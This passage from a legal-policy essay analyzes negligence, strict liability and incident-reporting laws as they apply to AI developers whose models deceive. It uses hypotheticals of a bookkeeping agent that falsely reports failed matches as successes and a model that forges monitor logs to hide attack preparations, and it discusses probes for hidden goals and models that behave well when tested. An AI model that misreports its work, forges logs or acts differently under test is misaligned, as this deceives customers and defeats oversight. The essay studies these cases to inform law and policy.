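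The customers might accept that bargain, because their losses are purely financial. Courts often dismiss negligence claims for such losses, but as Choi notes, they make an exception for professional malpractice. Treating developers as professionals could therefore give the customers a claim they would otherwise lack, though a harder one to win. Doing so still seems premature, because a handful of competing companies would set the custom, and all of them would save money if it were undemanding.

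### Red-teaming, probes and monitoring

How much red-teaming reasonable care requires depends heavily on what realistic tests cost. The 150,000 tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a false report cost $30,000 if software can generate and grade each one for 20 cents, but $7.5 million if people have to build them at $50 each. When each false report costs $2,000, the automated tests can pay for themselves within a month, even if the developer initially saw only a 10% chance of the fault. With the same initial estimate, the handmade tests would be worth the money only if the fault would otherwise continue for more than 15 years.

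The value of a test before release also depends on how soon the developer would find the fault afterward. If the short program runs from the first day, it will expose the fault after roughly seven false reports, or about $14,000 of losses, so even the automated tests are hard to justify for this fault. Red-teaming matters much more if the developer cannot see its customers' sessions, or if one failure could cause an irreparable loss. If the model recognizes a test and behaves well during it, the test prevents very little loss, and the developer should get little credit for paying for it.

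Probes raise the question of when a research method becomes a precaution that careful developers must take. Under Choi's account, a developer would not have to use research that is not yet established in practice. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a developer should not wait for others to adopt a method that is available, affordable and reasonably reliable. Probes already cost little to run but are not yet reliable on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

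A sensible rule would require a developer to rely on a probe once outside researchers have reproduced its results on similar models and on the kind of deception the developer has reason to fear, provided that false flags are few enough for the losses at stake. Use by a competitor would be strong evidence that a probe meets this standard, as other tugs' use of radios was in The T.J. Hooper. By this standard, a developer did not have to rely on probes for hidden goals in the spring of 2026. The good results published in October came from models that researchers had trained to hide a goal, and a court could reasonably want evidence from a commercial product before requiring every developer to use probes. But testing a probe is much less burdensome than monitoring every session with it. A large developer that suspected a hidden goal and could have run the published probe in a week would have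 trouble explaining why it did not.

Monitoring after release usually offers the best value because customers supply realistic cases at no cost to the developer. But it also burdens privacy when the developer's employees read other companies' financial records. The developer can reduce that burden by having software make the comparison and show people only the mismatches, or by giving business customers the program to run themselves. A developer that says confidentiality prevented it from checking should expect a jury to ask why it tried neither.

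### Holding back or limiting the product

Sometimes no affordable check works, but the developer can still withhold the model or restrict its uses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a responsible developer may have to hold a model back until safeguards improve enough to make it reasonably safe. Weil is writing about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but Hand's formula applies to ordinary products too. When the precaution is withholding a product, the burden in the formula is the benefit people lose by not having it.

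For the bookkeeping agent, that burden is more than reasonable care requires. If a session is worth $2 to a customer, the developer would give up $20 million a month of benefit from 10 million sessions to prevent $1 million of losses from 200 false reports at $5,000 each. But suppose the largest 1% of accounts suffer half the losses. Excluding those accounts, or requiring an accountant to check them, would give up at most $200,000 of benefit and prevent $500,000 of losses, so a careful developer would do one or the other.

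The answer can differ for an agent that tests household gas alarms. Suppose it also saves $2 a session and hides a failed test once in 50,000 sessions, but one hidden failure in 50 kills somebody. If the court values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $4 a session, twice the benefit. If no check or restriction reduces that risk, a careful developer would not release the agent.

### Who should pay for undetectable faults?

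If no check works and releasing the bookkeeping agent is still reasonable, customers bear the $1 million monthly loss under negligence law. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer, at a cost of 10 cents a session, but might not change the amount of deception.

Weil prefers strict liability, at least for advanced systems that nobody fully understands. He compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous and imposes strict liability for them, because they can cause serious harm even when everyone is careful. He thinks the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. If a driver hits somebody with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had done the usual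 testing, not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

Weil takes this argument further in a more recent manuscript, which Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" where a harmful behavior emerges that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because the court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

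Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. A court can treat the release itself as careless if a large risk remains. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to keep a drug off the market. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which a British judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. He adds that social norms allow drivers to take the scenic route, but do not allow developers to release a dangerous system just because its faults are hard to predict. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he looked at argued that they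 had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can cover the decision to release, but his cases also show how limited that coverage is. *Lance* requires the company to have actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. An agent that is honest in 49,999 sessions out of 50,000 is far from that harmful. The woman in *Bolton* lost because cricket balls had very rarely been hit out of the ground. A developer is negligent for releasing a model only if the release was an unreasonable risk given what it should have known. If the risk was reasonable and a few customers were harmed anyway, they recover nothing in negligence, and Weil's objection still holds on this point.

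But strict liability also has a serious drawback. Ramakrishnan objects to making developers pay for all the harm their models cause when they capture only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a student learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. He also considers a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, the model would probably refuse many people who had good reasons to ask.

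Weil has suggested subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing a particular question. The government would have to subsidize particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which he considers impractical.

This objection is strong for misuse and for difficult advice, but weak for the bookkeeping agent, because nobody benefits when the agent reports a failed match as a success. Ramakrishnan himself writes that a carefully drawn strict-liability rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objections, although he thinks negligence law can achieve much the same result.

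Weil's category also probably wouldn't cover the agent, because ordinary bookkeeping is hard to compare to dynamite. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply the category to manufacturers whose dangerous products have left their control. Legislatures could change the rule for the worst cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, so the bookkeeping customers would need a broader law.

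### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" within negligence law. Normally a plaintiff has to produce some evidence that the defendant was careless, or the judge ends the case before the jury can decide it. For AI this can require costly experts, and many of the best qualified have worked for the leading laboratories, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further proof, but would not have to.

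He offers three possible definitions of a malfunction. The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, it violated a clear expectation of safety, or it acted against the developer's specific intentions. The bookkeeping agent would probably meet all three. A human bookkeeper who knowingly reported failed reconciliations as successful could be liable for fraud, customers clearly expect truthful reports, and the developer presumably intended the agent to provide them.

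The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, which Rane used to support a broader presumption about unpredictable models. Ramakrishnan relies on the kind of accident, and on the idea that clear malfunctions usually result from carelessness. Either the developer omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or it knew about the risk and released the model anyway. He does not rely on the developer's control over the model, because careful developers control their models too.

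That inference is weaker for rare faults. Suppose careful and careless developers each handle half of all bookkeeping sessions. If the careless developers' agents hide failures ten times as often, they produce 10 of every 11 false reports, and a jury can reasonably infer carelessness from a single false report. If they hide failures only 1.5 times as often, they produce 60% of the false reports, and the inference would be wrong 40% of the time. The second case is more realistic for a fault so rare that good testing usually misses it. The doctrine would work better if judges told jurors how often carefully tested agents malfunction in the same way.

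This is a reason to prefer the milder version of the doctrine. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger one, in which the developer loses unless it proves it was careful. The bookkeeping developer could try to meet that burden with its 3,000 clean tests, but the stronger version comes close to strict liability for a fault that nobody could have found. The milder version still saves the customer from finding an expert before she knows what the developer's records contain.

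None of this helps the customer if the developer owed her no duty of care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. Under existing law, he writes, the consumer could not recover from the developer because the loss is purely financial. He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release an agent whose conduct would be fraud if a person did it, at least where the victim reasonably relied on it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, where the majority let the foundation's claim proceed even though, as the dissent pointed out, the foundation had lost only money. But the majority emphasized that the employer knew or should have known about its employee's tendency to commit fraud. A court that followed it closely would ask what the developer should have known about its agent,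 so the customer's claim would again depend on constructive knowledge.

### Losses larger than the company

A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a developer facing that risk better incentives than strict liability does. Under strict liability, once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the developer, a loss five times larger costs it nothing more. Under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, in which case it pays nothing and survives. Its lawyers can also cite that possibility to argue for better testing.

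One of his examples involves a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last column of the table shows each program's cost plus the developer's expected loss from bankruptcy if it always has to pay for the damage.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
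|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

A self-interested developer under strict liability would choose the basic program. Hand's formula requires the comprehensive program, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. But if courts excuse only developers with the comprehensive program, this developer will still choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million instead of $200 million. A negligence rule improves the outcome only if courts also excuse developers with the advanced program, which would then cost this developer $50 million in total. So the insolvency argument is sound in principle, but in this example it works only if courts require less care than the formula does.

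Weil also recognizes the bankruptcy problem, and would address it by awarding punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the much larger risk that the deception revealed. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities.

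Punitive damages can deter catastrophes only if smaller warning incidents are common enough. Weil estimates that 1,000 such incidents per catastrophe would let courts cover harms up to 1,000 times what insurance can pay, but that ten would be far too few for the worst risks. A model that deceives very well may produce few warning incidents. Weil's proposal also needs either proof of what the developer knew or a change to the usual requirement of conscious disregard.

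### The draft SAFE AI Act

Congress could make much of this dispute unnecessary. In November, three House members published an outline of a federal AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act followed within weeks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

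If the final text does not require fault, an injured third party would not have to prove what the developer knew, what it should have known or how much checking was reasonable. The developer could not defend itself by pointing to the 3,000 clean tests or by showing that nobody could have found the flaw. What the developer knew would still matter for punitive damages, unless the law excluded them.

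Who benefits from the rule could depend on the phrase "third parties". A bank that relied on false books when lending money would probably qualify. The small business that used the agent might not, because it is a customer, and it might have only a negligence or contract claim. The word "unintended" is easier to apply to the bookkeeping agent, since its developer did not want it to hide failed matches, but harder if training rewarded the agent for reporting success and the developer understood what that might lead to. A court should not let such a developer avoid the rule by arguing that the deception was intended.

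Like the SAFE AI Act, two other proposals would make suing easier. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill for the states, would classify the most advanced models as products and list factors for deciding when one is defective. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it. For now, a customer deceived by an agent will usually have to show that the developer should have checked the agent more carefully.

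## What must a developer keep finding out after release?

In a negligence case, a court judges a developer's checking after somebody has been harmed, but reporting laws apply sooner. They require a developer to tell a regulator about an incident within a fixed time after the developer "discovers" the incident, "learns" certain facts or "becomes aware" of them. Depending on which verb the law uses, the reporting period for the same fault can start weeks earlier or later. Most of these laws also cover reporting incidents in much more detail than looking for them.

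### Discovery in California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

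Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve injury, death or a catastrophe, but the fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

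Suppose a model that helps run a developer's data center forges the logs its monitor reads, so that nobody sees it gathering tools for an attack on a power grid. That would probably qualify. But the better the model is at forging logs, the longer the developer will take to discover the forgery, and if the developer never discovers it, the 15 days will not begin.

SB 53 does not define "discovering". The state could argue that a developer discovers what a diligent one would have found, since the U.S. Supreme Court has read "discovery" that way in deadlines for filing lawsuits. The developer could answer that those deadlines stop careless plaintiffs from suing late, whereas SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts tend to read penalty laws narrowly. Lawmakers can also expressly cover undiscovered incidents, as federal health regulators have. The developer probably has the better argument, in which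 case the 15 days to report an incident run from when the developer actually knows of it.

The duty to look comes mostly from the developer's own promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents. A vague framework requires less than a specific one, but if the developer commits in its framework to reviewing agents' logs every week, skipping a review breaks the law even if the logs contain nothing alarming.

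SB 53 applies something like constructive knowledge to a developer's public statements. A developer may not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but unreasonably says its model never deceives its monitors could therefore be liable if the claim is false and the deception bears on catastrophic risk.

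California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

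OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to extend it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. One expert thought this might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford. The amendment would create a duty to look for serious incidents, but it would not help deceived customers. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, and an agent can lie to its own customers without doing either.

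### Reasonable belief in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The deception clause in the amended act is almost word for word the same as California's but has a different trigger.

The text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. If the engineers responsible for the monitor have seen that its logs contain forged entries, the 72 hours have started even if no manager has declared an incident.

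This still falls short of constructive knowledge, because the developer has to learn the facts. Forged entries that nobody has read do not start the deadline running, even if they would have been easy to find. A single flag from a probe whose flags are right once in 830 times would not start it either, since it would hardly support a reasonable belief.

New York's act sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them, so a deceived customer cannot sue under the act but keeps any other legal rights. In July, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as mirroring the other two.

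The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write a particular probe into a statute. But a reporting law can only make a developer disclose what it has found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

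### Europe's separate rules for systems and models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act calls the company responsible for such a system its "provider", which may not be the developer of the model inside it. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the tool's provider.

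Article 72 of the act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must actively and systematically collect and analyze data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Neither California nor New York imposes such a general duty.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider "becomes aware" of the incident, ten days if someone has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The wording also appears to let these periods start when the organization using the system becomes aware, even if the provider has not yet heard. A provider may send an incomplete report first, and must investigate afterward.

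Article 55 also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The EU published a code of practice to help them comply. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not follow it must show compliance in other ways.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when developers "become aware of the involvement of their model." Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm.

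Besides requiring developers to monitor their models, the chapter requires them to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. A developer that has promised to do this will find it hard to argue that it could not have known about an incident described in a newspaper. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations of developers worldwide. An American plaintiff could cite the chapter as evidence of what careful developers do.

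The EU code and the state laws can treat the same conduct differently. California could require a report on the model that forged its data center's logs before the model harmed anyone, whereas the EU code sets a deadline only once there is a serious incident. If an agent hid a failed gas-alarm test and one person died, the EU code would require a report within ten days. California would require one only if hiding the test result counted as a "loss of control" of the model, a term SB 53 does not define.

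### The lies that none of these laws reach

The bookkeeping agent falls outside all of these reporting rules, even if its developer built it on a frontier model. It deceives customers, and the American clauses cover deception of the developer. If it also hid its failures from the developer's monitor, the catastrophic-risk condition would still exclude it. Even at $1 million a month, the customers' losses would take 83 years to reach $1 billion, and the law counts only losses from a single incident. (The state definitions do include theft by false pretense, so a billion-dollar swindle by an unsupervised agent could qualify.)

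Ordinary bookkeeping is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The EU code might cover the underlying model, and it defines deception broadly, as behavior that can "systematically produce false beliefs in others". But the developer would have to report the deception only if it caused serious harm of a listed kind, and modest financial losses spread over many small businesses would probably not count.

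Most everyday deception falls outside these laws. None of them would require OpenAI to report how often GPT-5.4 claims to have completed work it has not done. They also do not cover a chatbot that invents a search result, or lies to keep a lonely user talking, unless something much worse follows.

Consumer-protection law covers many misleading claims, and the AI Act bans systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. But neither sets a deadline based on what the developer has learned about its model.

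### Older rules that deem discovery

American hospitals cannot as easily claim they did not know. Under section 164.404 of the federal health-privacy rules, a hospital must notify patients when somebody improperly obtains their unsecured medical information. It must do so without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The rule treats the breach as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence".

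Suppose a nurse looks up a celebrity's records in January and the hospital's access log shows it. If a diligent hospital would have noticed in February, the 60-day notification period begins in February, even if nobody reads the log until June. A separate federal rule requires hospitals to review such logs regularly, so the hospital cannot easily argue that a diligent hospital would not have read them. AI developers have no equivalent general rule, so before a court could deem them to have discovered a deception, it would have to decide how often a diligent developer checks for one.

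The health rule also excludes the knowledge of the person who committed the breach, since otherwise the hospital would be deemed to have discovered every breach the moment an employee committed it. An AI law with deemed discovery would need a similar exclusion for the model's own information about its lies.

Section 1115.11 of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules, which deems a firm to know what due care would have shown, has a similar effect. The rules also direct firms to evaluate many kinds of evidence, including quality-control data, lawsuits and reports from testing laboratories. They allow about five working days for information to get from the employee who received it to the person responsible for reporting.

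Section 803.50 of the federal device rules gives medical-device makers 30 days to report after they become aware of information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. This resembles New York's reasonable-belief trigger, but the device rule also covers near misses. Makers must report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A comparable rule for AI would cover a gas-alarm agent that hid a failed test in an empty house.

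Device makers must also include in their reports whatever is reasonably known to them, which covers facts they could get by contacting the hospital or testing the device. So a maker has no duty to report until it receives some information, but it is then responsible for what else a reasonable inquiry would reveal.

### Warning customers after the sale

Reports to a regulator may never reach the people affected. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The health rule, by contrast, requires notice to patients, and in many states the common law can require a seller to warn its customers.

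The duty goes back at least to *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959). General Motors learned that the power brakes on some new 1953 Buicks could fail without warning. It told dealers to repair any affected cars that came in but did not warn the owners. One owner whose brakes had failed took his car to a dealer, where a mechanic forgot about the brakes, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that learns of a dangerous hidden defect soon after sale must warn promptly.

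General Motors had actual knowledge, but Section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* also covers a seller that "reasonably should know" of a substantial risk. The seller must warn if it can identify the customers, they are probably unaware of the risk, they could act on a warning, and the risk is large enough to justify the burden of warning. Not every state has adopted the section.

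In its commentary, the Institute mostly rejects a duty to keep looking for risks, although "should know" sounds like one. It considers constant monitoring of products in the field too burdensome for most sellers, though courts have long expected it of drug companies. A duty to warn after sale typically arises when new information reaches the seller.

That reasoning makes much less sense for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers than it did for a Buick, which might have changed hands twice before its brakes failed. The developer processes every session, knows which account it belongs to, and can warn all its customers in an afternoon. The EU's new product liability rules likewise treat a product as within its maker's control while the maker can still update it. A court applying section 10 to a hosted model could reasonably treat its developer more like a drug company than a carmaker.

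Section 10 covers only harm to people and property, so the bookkeeping customers would probably need a promise in their contract or a court willing to extend the duty.

### Sixty days with the bookkeeping agent

Suppose on day 1 an engineer investigating a slow server sees a log entry showing that a match failed and the agent then reported success. The log does not record retries, so a second attempt may have worked. He makes a note and goes back to the server. On day 20, a customer complains that the agent reported her June accounts as reconciled when they were off by $5,000, and attaches her ledger, her bank statement and the agent's message. Her complaint waits in a queue. On day 60, the team compares a month of success messages with actual matches and confirms the fault. The agent has made about 400 false reports since day 1.

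The table assumes, contrary to fact, that each rule covers this fault. For the EU code, it uses the 15-day category.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Last day to report or notify |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Facts in the complaint, day 20 | Day 23 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness from the complaint, day 20 | Day 35 |
| EU code of practice | Awareness of the model's involvement, day 20 | Day 35 |
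| Consumer-product rules | The complaint, followed by 10 working days to investigate | About day 35 |
| Medical-device rules | Information in the complaint, day 20 | Day 50 |
| Health-privacy rules | Diligent follow-up of the log entry, about day 5 | About day 65 |
| SB 53 | Confirmation, day 60 | Day 75 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The customer could have changed her ledger after the agent finished, so the developer might deny that her complaint supported a reasonable belief. If a court agreed, New York's deadline would move to day 63. California's deadline might be about day 40 if a court read "discovering" to include what diligence would reveal, and if a diligent team would have run the comparison within five days of the complaint. If the engineer should have recognized what he saw on day 1, the consumer-product deadline would be about day 16.

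The health-privacy reporting period starts first but is so long that its deadline is almost the last. In the 52 days between New York's deadline and California's, the agent could make about 350 more false reports. To stop them, the developer has to fix the agent or warn its customers, since notifying a regulator does neither. A careful developer would do so as soon as it could, whatever the reporting deadline.

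The rules differ more if the customer never complains. The EU, New York and medical-device clocks would then probably start on day 60, as California's does. The health-privacy clock would still start around day 5, because it depends on what the developer could have found. Customers usually don't complain about model deception, so deemed discovery matters most in these cases.

### Sessions the developer cannot see

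Many developers promise business customers that employees will not read their data, or that the company will delete it quickly. European data-protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data. A developer that handles data only on a customer's behalf generally has to follow the customer's instructions, so it cannot decide by itself to read a year of ledgers to look for deception.

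Suppose the bookkeeping developer deletes all logs after 14 days. The log entry from day 1 is gone when the complaint arrives on day 20, so nobody can check whether the two are connected. The fault happens about seven times aday, so the comparison program would still find a new case within hours. But the developer would lose the list of customers it has already misled, which it needs to warn them.

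Deleting session records does more damage when a deception is very rare. If a false statement occurs once in 10 million sessions, deleting that session may destroy the only evidence from that month. A court should not deem the developer to know what the session contained unless reasonable care required the developer to keep it.

The developer can often keep much less than the whole session. For the bookkeeping agent, the developer needs to know only whether the match failed and whether the agent reported success. Storing those two yes-or-no facts for 10 million sessions takes about 2.5 megabytes, and an account number is needed only where the two conflict. This works because the agent's false report contradicts a record. If the agent instead gave subtly misleading advice about cash flow, a reviewer might have to read the conversation, and the privacy objection would be much stronger.

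The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU code requires developers to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite them before learning of the incident. It therefore wants developers to track these signs continuously.

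In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The complaint on day 20 might create that expectation. If the developer then lost the record of the customer's session because it let automatic deletion continue, a federal court could order measures to make up for the harm to her case. The court could also tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavorable to the developer, but only if the developer meant to deprive her of it.

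### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can run a copy. They cannot see the sessions run on those copies, may not know who the users are, and cannot replace the copies if they find a fault. Under section 10 of the *Restatement*, these developers would probably have no duty to warn people they cannot identify, though they could post a warning on the model's download page.

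SB 53 still applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the California Legislature defined "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. The developer must report the incidents it discovers that pertain to its frontier models, but it has far fewer ways to discover them.

It is also unclear whether a model that someone else has retrained still counts as the original developer's for this purpose. Whoever retrained it counts as a frontier developer only if they used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If neither is responsible, nobody has to report what the retrained model does.

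Open weights make some deception easier to find because outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity, which they cannot do with a hosted model, and publish what they find. A developer held to an expert's knowledge would have to follow that research, and the developer can always test its own copy of the model.

But rare faults become harder to recognize. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the bookkeeping agent for 10,000 sessions a month. Together they get the same 200 false reports a month as before, but each company gets one about every five months and would probably treat it as a glitch. The pattern appears only if somebody combines the companies' experience. The reporting channel that the EU code asks for could do this with little effort. If the companies noticed and passed on just 5% of the false reports, the developer would hear of about ten a month.

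## Does deemed knowledge make developers look harder or look away?

Under California's reporting law, a developer that never discovers an incident probably never has to report it. Ignorance can also help a developer in lawsuits. If the bookkeeping developer compares its agent's success messages with the actual matches, it will find about 200 false reports a month. It then has to fix the agent and warn its customers, and its dated findings become the best evidence against it. If it delays the fix, those findings may also support punitive damages. A developer that never makes the comparison avoids all this unless somebody else finds the fault.

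The willful blindness doctrine counteracts the incentive to look away, as Sarch notes in *Criminally Ignorant*, but only for a developer that already suspects the fault. Constructive knowledge also applies to a developer that suspects nothing, but it encourages searching only if courts can work out what the developer would have found had it searched.

### Choosing ignorance about chemicals

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American courts gave chemical manufacturers a good reason not to study their products. People who sued over cancer had to produce research showing that the chemical could cause it. Usually only the manufacturer could do that research, and if it did none, most victims had no case. Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that did the research and found a danger gave the victims' lawyers their evidence.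 One that tested thoroughly and found nothing could not count on protection, because only some courts accepted the state-of-the-art defense.

Wagner distinguished two reasons for not knowing whether a chemical is dangerous. Sometimes science cannot answer the question, for example because researchers are not allowed to feed people a suspected poison. In other cases, nobody has run an available, affordable test. Courts made victims bear the consequences of both kinds of ignorance, but Wagner wanted manufacturers to bear the consequences of skipping basic tests. The bookkeeping agent's false reports are the kind of fault an affordable test would reveal.

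The comparison with chemicals is imperfect. A bookkeeping customer who notices the fault can compare the agent's message with her bank statement, which is much easier than tracing a cancer to a solvent used decades ago. Her difficulty is showing what the developer would have found if it had looked. Someone a model has steered toward a bad investment with subtly misleading advice is closer to the cancer patient, because he may never connect his loss to the model.

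Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), is about companies that control the research on which their own liability depends. She argues that tort law should make them disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. Her proposal builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy," which uses lawsuits to make companies produce missing research.

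This remedy may suit AI better than chemicals. Nobody can recreate a worker's exposure to a solvent in 1960, but a developer that has kept the May version of its agent can still run the test it skipped. A court would have to restrict the test to methods available in May. The result could still be misleading if the agent can distinguish the test from real use, or if the developer has deleted the real sessions needed to make the test realistic.

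### Relying on the developer to find the danger

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages investigation in every industry, but that the effect is more worrying in AI. A few companies have most of the expertise and technology needed to study the most advanced models, so society depends on them to discover the risks. Makers of cars and chemicals also face regulators that can demand tests or order recalls, while he considers the equivalent rules for AI weak. The reporting laws in California and New York only partly address this concern.

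Under strict liability, a developer would pay whether or not it knew about a danger, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Evidence that the developer knew could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused their injury, which gives the developer a reason to avoid creating evidence that it did.

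He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use the model for a cyberattack, logs on the developer's servers could show it, but if the criminals run a downloaded copy, the victims may never learn which model was involved. Under negligence law, the developer has to weigh the advantage of being harder to trace against the risk that a jury will find the open release careless. Strict liability removes that risk from the decision, because liability no longer depends on whether the release was careless.

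Ramakrishnan used to be more optimistic about lawsuits. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate them.

### What a search is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent and can search it for one kind of deception. The search costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a fault that would cost $10 million to fix, so searching costs $5 million on average. A careful developer would search, because without the search there is a 30% chance that customers will lose $40 million, or $12 million on average.

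If liability requires actual knowledge, a developer pays nothing for not searching. A developer that cares only about its own costs saves $5 million by not searching.

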